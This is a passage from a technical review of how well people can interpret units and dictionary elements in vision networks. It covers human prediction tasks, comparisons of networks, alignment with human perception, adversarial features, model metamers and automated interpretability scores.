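Borowski and colleagues' test questions had a similar limitation. The researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, then took one query image from around hundredth place and the other from the bottom 20. They chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could reach, and they warn that results might be worse with less extreme images. A later study of several networks found that accuracy does fall on such images.

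For example, the images that most strongly activate one AlexNet unit nearly all show monarch butterflies, but many monarchs barely activate it and many other things activate it moderately. A participant who thought the unit responded to monarchs would probably still get every question about it right, because the task doesn't test the part of the activation range where this idea fails.

People can also choose correctly without forming any idea of what activates the unit. On a web page about the study, Borowski and colleagues say that the task amounts to deciding which of the two query images in the middle looks more like the images on the right. Two photographs of dogs look alike for many reasons, most of which may be irrelevant to the unit. Some participants also chose one query image because the other clearly resembled the weakly activating images on the left. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues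 (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another even when uninformative photographs replaced the strongly activating ones. Ross and colleagues' simpler task had a similar weakness.

The patch task makes simple matching less useful, but like the other task, it only tests how changing the input affects the unit's activation. It doesn't measure the effect on the network's output. A participant could answer every question in both tasks correctly and still not know whether the network uses the unit at all. To find out, a researcher would have to change the unit's activation and observe the output, as Leavitt and Morcos recommend. People could then try to predict that result too.

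## Comparing whole vision networks with human participants

The prediction task scores one unit, and averaging over many units gives a score for a network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used such averages to ask whether larger networks are easier for people to interpret. One reason to expect this is that, if the superposition hypothesis is right, a unit is less likely to represent several features when the network has more units. Another is that networks trained on more data make decisions that agree better with people's, which might mean that they rely on features people would recognise.

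### Nine networks

The nine networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some differed mainly in their training. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer (which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens), each came in two versions. One version was trained on about a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and the other was trained first on 400 million images. A third ResNet-50 was trained to resist small changes to a picture that are designed to fool a network.

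For each network, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeatedly drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, until they had 84 units. Later layers of convolutional networks usually contain more units, so this procedure gives early layers more weight than a draw from all units would. Workers on Mechanical Turk then did Borowski and colleagues' task, with either photographs or feature visualizations as reference images. Each worker answered one question about each of 40 units, so the 63 workers assigned to each combination of network and image type gave 2,520 answers, or 30 per unit.

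More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The checks excluded anyone who missed more than one of five catch trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen over 90% of the time. About 10,570 answers were rejected only because the person had taken part before. Discarding 43% of the answers probably raises the scores, since people who find the task hard may fail the checks along with people who aren't trying. But the same checks applied to all nine networks, so this matters less for comparisons between them.

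With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, although the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Networks that make more human-like decisions did not score higher either. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored below InceptionV1. On the study's web page, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel describe InceptionV1 as "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". This claim is stronger than their statistics support, because most of the differences between networks with photographs were not significant.

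Feature visualizations helped participants less than photographs did in all seven networks for which the study used both. Researchers had tuned the standard visualization settings for InceptionV1, so using them would have put the other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore searched for settings for each unit that made the images as varied as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. They left out the two vision transformers because they found no visualization method they trusted for those networks. Participants' scores with visualizations tended to be lower for more accurate networks. Scores were significantly higher for the ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to images than for any other network except InceptionV1, but photographs still helped much more for that ResNet-50.

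These results support step 3 of the argument, since a developer could not have worked out from a network's size or accuracy how well people could predict its units. They are less informative about any single design choice, because there are only one or two comparisons for each choice.

Networks with similar average scores can also differ in how scores vary across layers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that later layers scored higher in the vision transformer trained on 400 million images, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between a layer's position and its score. The correlation was weaker (0.39) in the ResNet-50 trained on the same images. In the other seven networks it was between −0.16 and 0.28 and not significant. Training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder, which would leave the average about the same.

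### How precise the scores are

If 24 of 30 answers about a unit are correct, its interpretability score is 0.80. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) = 0.80 ± 0.14

so the unit's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. Nobody could say with confidence that people understand this unit better than one with 20 correct answers. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula assumes 30 independent answers. In the study, three people answered each version of a question, so an unusually easy set of images counted three times.

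Averages over units are firmer. In a pilot study, the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 84 units, that makes a network's average accurate to about

1.96 × 0.15 / √84 ≈ 0.03

and a difference between two networks accurate to about 4.5 percentage points. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel planned the study to detect a difference of 10 points, which they would consider practically relevant. The evidence that no network is 10 points better than the rest is therefore good, but a gap as small as the one between ResNet-50 (83%) and ViT-B (80%) could be due to chance.

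If only the average matters, it is better to test more units and ask fewer questions about each. The squared error of the average is roughly

(variance between units) / (number of units) + (variance of a single answer) / (total number of answers)

For a fixed number of answers, the last term does not change, so adding units can only reduce the error. Based on the pilot's figures, spreading the 2,520 answers over 2,520 units would roughly halve the error but would leave no usable scores for individual units.

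Money limits how many units these experiments can test. The experiment cost about $12,000, and testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in the same way would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published a dataset for developers of automated measures, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It covers 767 units and records each person's choice, confidence and reaction time. The web page for one such measure, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes the 2023 comparison as "a noisy average over a few units".

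Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel expected people to do better on units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the picture, and on units that are active for few pictures. They found that neither property predicted the scores to any useful degree.

### Less extreme test images

The 80% score is for the easiest version of the task, in which the query images come from the extremes of activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on two of the networks, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the one trained on 400 million images, using less extreme query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. The reference images still came from the extremes.

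Even the 99th percentile is less extreme than it sounds, because ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs. About 12,800 of them rank above an image at that percentile, and about 192,000 rank above an image at the 85th.

Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. With feature visualizations, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested only down to the 99th percentile, it dropped almost to chance. Nearly every unit became harder, but how much harder had little to do with its original score. A unit that people seemed to understand well in the easy version could be among those they understood poorly in the next. (By an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level of difficulty, but the decline was just as clear for those 63.)

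The harder version would be unfair if a unit's strongest images formed a separate group with its own content, because the reference images would then not help participants identify the query images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for such groups by plotting the activations of 15 units and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly. This is only partly reassuring, because the 15 units came from InceptionV1, which was not in the difficulty test, and because content can change even where the curve is smooth. A polysemantic unit might respond most strongly to cats and a little less strongly to cars, with enough overlap to leave no gap in the curve. Someone shown nine cats as reference images would then have no way to tell that the unit also responds to cars.

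In that case the problem would lie more with the reference images than with the participants. But researchers who inspect a unit usually also look at the images that activate it most strongly, so they would be misled in the same way.

### Solving a trial by category

Extreme images also let participants answer correctly without understanding what a unit responds to. A unit that responds to fish scales will have fish among its strongest images, and its weakest images might all be dogs. A participant who sees fish on one side, dogs on the other, and one of each in the middle will choose the fish. The participant need not have thought about scales, and would make the same choice if the unit responded to fins or water.

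Colin and colleagues examine the semantic confound in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. In one trial, participants could reject a query image because it showed a monkey, which was easier than working out what the strongly activating images had in common.

They reduced the problem by matching categories. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. For the strongly activating images in each trial, a program searched the 400 most weakly activating images for a set with the same mix of ImageNet labels, so that beagles would be compared with other beagles. If it found too few, it searched again using broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so beagles might be compared with other hounds. Broader categories made the control weaker, and many trials had only a broad match. After checking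 the trials by hand, Colin and colleagues judged the control only a partial success.

### Units and dictionary elements

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their approach assumes features line up with individual units. Colin and colleagues tested whether people do better with dictionary elements. They started with 80 units from ResNet50, nearly the same ones as in the earlier study. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Each participant did the prediction task either for units or for these directions.

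The March 2026 revision of the paper reports 16,835 responses from 481 participants, of whom 392 passed the quality checks. It replaces the third experiment of the 2024 version with a test of VGG16, an older convolutional network.

| Experiment | Correct with dictionary elements | Correct with units | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50, no control for category | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| II: ResNet50, partial control | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
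| III: VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

People did better with dictionary elements than with units every time. In ResNet50, the gap was wider with the control for category than without it, which would make sense if category had been helping people more with units. In the 2024 version, most of the change came from the last block of layers, where accuracy on units dropped steeply once the categories matched. Units near the output tend to track whole categories, so relying on category should help most there. But the difference between the two experiments was not significant in any of that version's statistical tests.

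The advantage of dictionary elements also depends on which elements one picks. *Local vs distributed representations* describes a second selection rule, which kept the direction that was most often strongest over 2,900 photographs instead of 300. Colin and colleagues also ran the experiment with these directions, and people did no better with them than with units. After further analysis, they kept the first rule. The scores in the table therefore describe directions that dominate the images that activate a unit most strongly. They give little evidence about the other nine directions from each factorisation, which an engineer would also have to interpret to understand a whole layer.

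A direction could be easy to recognise and still be irrelevant to the network. To check, Colin and colleagues set one direction or one unit to zero and measured

importance = (score for the category before) − (score for the category after)

where the score is the network's raw output for a category. Removing a dictionary element usually lowered the score more than removing a unit did, especially in deep layers. Part of this may follow from what a dictionary element is. It combines many units, so removing it changes all of them at once, while the comparison removes only one.

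The 2024 version's third experiment replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with MACO feature visualizations. People did significantly worse with this mix than with photographs alone, which does not support the idea that the two kinds of image complement each other.

Colin and colleagues call the task a "loose proxy" for interpretability and prefer to say that its scores measure visual coherence, or how alike a set of images looks to people. They point out that learning a complex visual pattern usually takes practice with feedback, and a single trial gives little opportunity for that. On this reading, the experiments show that the images for a dictionary element look more alike than the images for a unit. That similarity is useful because a jumble of unrelated pictures would be hard for anyone to interpret, but it doesn't show that people understand what the element represents.

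### Rankings that depend on the basis

The choice of basis also affects comparisons between networks. ResNet50 and VGG16 score 76.2% and 77.1% when measured by their units, which is not a significant difference. An automated score, also computed on units, ranks VGG16 higher. But ResNet50 leads by 3.6 points when the networks are measured by dictionary elements. VGG16's dictionary elements align slightly better with its units (0.45 on a measure of alignment, compared with 0.40 for ResNet50), so looking only at units misses a little less in VGG16.

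This limits what the nine-network study can show about scale. The study found that larger networks do not have more predictable units. If larger networks also spread their features over more units, they could have become easier to interpret in another basis, and a study of units would not have detected the change. Anyone who claims that one network is more interpretable than another needs to name the basis, the people and the material they saw.

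Correcting for guessing can also reverse the ranking of two networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the baseline with uninformative reference images was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines from the 2023 scores of 83% and 80%, which leaves ResNet-50 with 23 percentage points and the transformer with about 26.

Subtraction is only one way to correct a score. Another common method divides the gain by the room that was left above the baseline:

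ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569

By this method the two are practically tied. The original averages are each uncertain by about 3 points, so the data don't support ranking one above the other. They do show that raw scores from this task are a poor way to compare networks whose baselines may differ by six points.

### Pointing and describing

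*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the two-way choice with tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. It compares six vision transformers using dictionary elements from sparse autoencoders trained on each network's last layer. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for many later uses. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

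For each element, participants saw a MACO visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and heat maps showing where in those photographs the element was active. One group then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the element to be active. A score of 50 means the spot had average activation, and 100 means it had the strongest. Other participants described the element in a sentence, and a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The study covered between 545 and 1,305 elements per network and asked few questions about each, which suits estimating a network's average.

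| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the network of comparable size trained with labels. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both tasks, so a developer who relied on confidence ratings would have picked the network whose elements people could locate least well.

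Some of the gaps between networks depend on how the heat maps are made. Colin and colleagues estimated the activation at each point in an image by hiding parts of the image and recording the effect, because it can't be read off directly. When they scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP depended less on the method.

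Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of capability, because neither the click scores nor the descriptions correlated significantly with how well the networks classify or segment images. But with only six networks, a correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance. The correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is compatible with either no relationship or a considerable trade-off. They acknowledge that the number of networks was small and that nearly all were of one size, so the gap could shrink or reverse in larger ones.

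Networks whose elements are active in small, confined regions had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91), and people's descriptions of their elements agreed more. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that concentrated activation did not predict which units people understood, but they compared units within a network and asked people to choose between whole photographs. Colin and colleagues compared averages across networks and gave people heat maps. A confined region makes a heat map easier to read, but it may do little for someone who has only the photographs.

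## Whether human-like representations are easier for people to interpret

Greater capability did not make the six networks' dictionary elements easier for people to locate or describe, but resemblance to human perception might. If a network groups images much as people do, its units or dictionary elements could represent things people already recognise, and developers could measure the resemblance instead of testing interpretability. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) point out in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* that researchers often do this with little direct evidence that people understand the resulting features.

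Researchers call such resemblance alignment with human perception. Marconato and colleagues used "aligned" more narrowly, for single coordinates that follow a person's concepts.

### Similarity judgments and shared errors

In an odd-one-out task with images, a person sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. Unlike in word intrusion, there is no planted intruder and so no correct answer. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) used 1.46 million such choices by 5,301 online workers. The photographs came from the THINGS dataset, which covers 1,854 kinds of object.

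A network's choice follows from its representations. For each pair of images, one calculates the cosine similarity,

S(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

and the image outside the most similar pair is the odd one. Suppose a layer with two units represents a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (2, 1) and a candelabra as (1, 3). The similarity is 0.99 for cat and dog, 0.60 for cat and candelabra, and 0.71 for dog and candelabra, so the candelabra is the odd one. The alignment score is the share of triplets on which this choice matches a person's. Guessing gives 33%, and the highest achievable score is about 67%, because people disagree about triplets such as knife, table and candelabra.

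Across all the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, alignment had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (0.099). Size and architecture also made little difference, but the training data and objective mattered much more. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation of each representation to the human choices, which raised alignment on new images too. However, *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that when each network's representation can be adjusted to fit the human data, predictive accuracy may no longer show which networks' representations resemble people's.

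A second approach is to check whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind to rank their nine networks and found that those with more human-like decisions did not tend to have higher interpretability scores.

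Representations that match human similarity judgments equally well could still differ in how interpretable they are. Rotating a representation leaves every odd-one-out choice unchanged, but it removed most of the detectors in Bau and colleagues' experiment. This argument is weaker for dictionary elements, because a sparse autoencoder can in principle learn the same elements from the rotated representation.

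### Broad categories and fine detail

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compares the click scores of the six vision transformers with their alignment. The scores come from 228 participants, about 40 per network, who clicked where they expected a dictionary element to be active in a new photograph. The researchers chose one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and tested the three elements that mattered most to the network's prediction for that photograph.

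To score a click, let p be the share of pixels in the heat map whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If the element is active in one small region, m might be 0.8. A click with p = 0.95 then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. Random clicks on this map would average only 0.35, although Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. Participants who saw no example images or heat maps would probably click on the main object and do better than random. The study had no such group, so it doesn't show how much the images and heat maps helped.

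| Network | Click score | ImageNet accuracy | Fine-grained alignment | Coarse-grained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 78.9% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 78.2% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0% | 85.1% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 41.9% |

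The click scores correlated with coarse-grained alignment (0.84, p = 0.04), which concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. They did not correlate significantly with fine-grained alignment (−0.41, p = 0.42), which concerns small visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. Colin and colleagues conclude that how a network organises broad categories matters more to people than how faithfully it captures visual detail.

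The conclusion is plausible, but six networks are too few to establish it. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.10). In the longer study of the same networks, Colin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.11) with a second dataset of coarse-grained judgments. They also reported about thirty correlations between interpretability and other properties, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. The fine-grained scores span only 4.3 points, too narrow a range to rule out an effect of larger differences.

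*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* found such an effect by changing alignment directly. It compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's fine-grained similarity judgments. The extra training raised fine-grained alignment from 86.8% to 95.5% and the median click score from 71.2 to 86.8, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. The experiment had 119 participants and also tested DINOv3, which scored 78.1, not significantly above the original DINOv2.

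This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across six networks, since both versions of DINOv2 started from the same weights. But the extra training also confined the elements to smaller regions, and Colin and colleagues found them less visually rich. Confined elements are easier to locate, so people may have scored higher because the elements became simpler, whether or not they became more human-like. The researchers did not report coarse-grained alignment for the new version, so that may have changed too.

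### Predictive patterns that people can't perceive

Similarity judgments compare people and networks on what is visible in a photograph, but networks can also respond to changes too small for people to notice. An adversarial example is an image altered in this way to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these alterations exploit real patterns in the data.

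Suppose a network has to distinguish two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f, which assigns a number to each image x, is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this correlation stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. A feature can be useful but not robust, in which case it helps on ordinary photographs but a tiny alteration can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to classify images:

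1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Chance is 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, each category always received the same wrong label, so the visible features of dogs, for example, always appeared with the label "cat". Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the random version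 and 64.4% in the harder one.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They add that constraining feature visualizations to look natural hides some of what the network uses. A person's description of a unit could therefore fit every visible pattern and still leave out part of what activates it.

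Researchers dispute how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as ordinary features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues allow for both kinds. Their experiment shows that some imperceptible patterns are predictive, but not that every adversarial example contains one.

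### Different images, same activations

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite mismatch, where images look very different to people but produce nearly the same activations in a network. They started from random noise and changed it step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a photograph. The activations at later layers then also matched, so the network put both images in the same category. They call the altered noise image a model metamer.

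About 20 participants per experiment sorted the metamers and ordinary photographs into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, but people did little better than chance on those from the late layers of ten standard vision networks. Many of these images looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with speech networks, whose metamers sounded like noise instead of words.

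A late layer can therefore have practically the same representation for a dog and for a patch of noise. Someone who concludes from photographs that one of the layer's units responds to dogs may correctly predict the unit's activation on other photographs, but will be wrong about the noise. How much this error matters depends on whether the network will ever receive such inputs.

Training networks on adversarial examples with the correct labels made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Similarly, in the nine-network comparison, people did better with feature visualizations from a ResNet-50 trained in a similar way than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. However, networks whose activations better predicted brain responses did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. A network can therefore score well on one measure of human-likeness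 and badly on another.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of standard networks. Across layers and networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks rather than from differences between networks in general and people. They also caution that passing their test proves little, since a model that copied its input would pass.

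### Alien features and artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a predictive pattern people can't perceive could be an artefact, something the processing method adds, rather than noise or a real feature of the world. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps predict where the light was, even though there was no flare in the scene. Neural networks could produce similar artefacts.

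However, a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise rely on complex patterns spread across the whole molecule. If so, refusing to use any pattern that people can't grasp would hold back science.

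Buckner proposes three ways to tell the cases apart. Researchers can trace which design choices produce which patterns, as when they found that an image-generating operation caused checkerboard marks. They can check whether different methods find the same pattern. They can also test whether the pattern helps them control something, for instance whether changing it makes a protein fold differently.

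The patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment do fairly well on the second test, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs. The quirks behind Feather and colleagues' metamers do badly. Neither result is decisive, since networks with similar designs and training data can share an artefact. Buckner also notes that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. For example, a film director who wants lens flares does not regard them as flaws.

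The purpose of interpreting a network also matters. A biologist using a network to learn about proteins needs to know whether its patterns are real. An engineer who wants to predict the network's mistakes has to account for any pattern that affects its output, including artefacts. People's inability to see a pattern doesn't justify leaving it out of the explanation in either case.

### The convergence hypothesis

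*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If this is right, and people represent the world in the same way, networks might eventually become easier to interpret as they become more capable.

Huh and colleagues' main measure lists, for each image, the k images with the most similar representations in each of two networks, and calculates the share that appears on both lists. If three of ten neighbours match, the overlap is 0.3. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks overlapped more with each other. When Huh and colleagues gave language models captions and vision networks the matching pictures, better language models also overlapped more with the vision networks.

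Later tests support a weaker claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. If a measure compares each image's k nearest neighbours in a set of n images, unrelated networks have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1) whatever their size, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 images. But for measures that compare all the images at once, the expected score rises with the number of units. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 24-layer networks have 576, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

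To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which representation, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. The convergence in global measures then largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which images are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the original hypothesis requires agreement by a strict criterion, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker criteria. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity also appears only with neighbour overlap.

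*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share structure but rejects the claim that they converge on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation stands for, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to both cats and foxes, the correlations can't show whether it represents "cat or fox" or represents "cat" and sometimes responds to foxes by mistake. The same ambiguity arises when people call a unit polysemantic.

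The part of the hypothesis that survived these tests gives little reason to expect easier interpretation. Colin and colleagues connect the shared neighbourhoods to their finding that all six networks agreed well with people on fine detail, but this agreement did not predict how well people located the elements. The networks differed in how well they agreed with people on broad categories, and the more accurate networks were not the more human-like. DINOv2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy but the second-lowest coarse-grained alignment. Neighbour overlap, like odd-one-out choices, also stays the same when the representation is rotated, so it can't show whether people can interpret individual units.

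## Image-similarity measures in place of human participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of InceptionV1 on people would cost $25,000, which is about $3.60 per unit. A laboratory could afford the full test once, but a developer tracking how the units change over 100 rounds of training would have to pay for it 100 times and wait for participants each time. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with a program that measures how similar images look.

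### An index and a simulated participant

If the images that activate a unit most look alike, people can probably see what they have in common. Klindt and colleagues turned this idea into an interpretability index, the average similarity between a unit's five most strongly activating images. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only three images, and that the similarities between them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The index is then

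(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

This calculation divides by the number of distinct pairs, as "average pairwise similarity" normally implies. The paper's formula instead counts every pair twice, adds each image's similarity to itself (here 1), and divides by the number of images, which gives (3 + 3.6)/3 = 2.2. Both versions rank units in the same order if every unit has the same number of images, so the difference matters only when comparing values across studies.

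The index also depends on the similarity measure. Klindt and colleagues tried average colour, category labels, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of a network such as AlexNet.

Klindt and colleagues checked the approach against people by simulating a participant in Borowski and colleagues' prediction task. Their program finds each query image's closest match among the nine strongly activating reference images and chooses the query image with the closer match. If the clock face's best match has a similarity of 0.7 and the ladder's has 0.4, it chooses the clock. They compared the program's choices with those of participants in the nine-network study. Agreement reached an AUC of 0.71 in the first two blocks of layers of a ResNet50, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and was weaker in later layers.

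This supports the index only indirectly, because the comparison with people used the simulated participant. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index for their main analysis because the simulated participant was often right on nearly every question, so its scores differed little between units. They then applied the index to an early layer of a different ResNet50, trained on CIFAR-10's small images, for which they had no human answers.

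In that layer, they grouped images with similar activations and treated each group's centre as a direction. These directions scored higher than the units and higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder. But in an untrained network, directions also scored higher than units. Colour was a good predictor of what activated the untrained network, while category labels became a better predictor after training.

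The result for the untrained network may not be a mistake, since people can also see that a direction's top images are all blue. But it means that a high score by itself is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Testing for learning requires comparing the score with the same network's score before training.

### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, simulate more of the task. Their program also uses the weakly activating reference images, and calculates a probability of answering correctly instead of making a single choice. It measures similarity with DreamSim, which compares how several vision networks represent two images. Other researchers had fine-tuned DreamSim on people's similarity judgments.

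Suppose the average similarities in one trial are as follows:

| Query image | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references |
|---|---|---|
| Clock face (correct) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ladder | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The program calculates how much better each query image fits the strong references than the weak ones, and takes the difference:

d = (0.50 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.40) = 0.25

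It then converts d into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/0.16)) = 0.83

The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such trials for the same unit. The constant 0.16 controls how quickly the probability rises, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose it using human answers for 5% of the tested units. Both the final paper and the earlier *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* multiply d by this constant. But DreamSim's similarities can't exceed 1, so multiplying can't give a probability above 0.65, and many published scores are far higher. Dividing d by 0.16, as in the example, fits the published range.

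### Agreement with people

Across the 767 units with human scores, the machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.80. Each human score is based on about 30 answers, and in a simulation of the resulting uncertainty, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.82. A better automated score might exist, but one could not tell from these answers that it was better.

The correlation for averages over whole networks was 0.98, which is less impressive than it looks. It comes from 14 experimental conditions (nine networks, two of them tested in several settings), and people's accuracy varied more with task difficulty than with the network, so much of the correlation may reflect difficulty. Averages are also easier to match than individual units. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with either of two older similarity measures, the network averages still matched the human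 ones well, but the correlation for individual units fell to 0.70 with one and 0.50 with the other.

As a stronger test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to predict people's accuracy on units of InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested on people. From each network, they took the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then gave the usual task to 236 online participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, with a correlation of 0.85 on the new data.

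This is good evidence that the score can find units on which people will do very well or very badly. It is weaker evidence about units in the middle, because choosing only the extremes tends to raise a correlation. The new units also came from two networks that were already in the human dataset.

### Seventy million units

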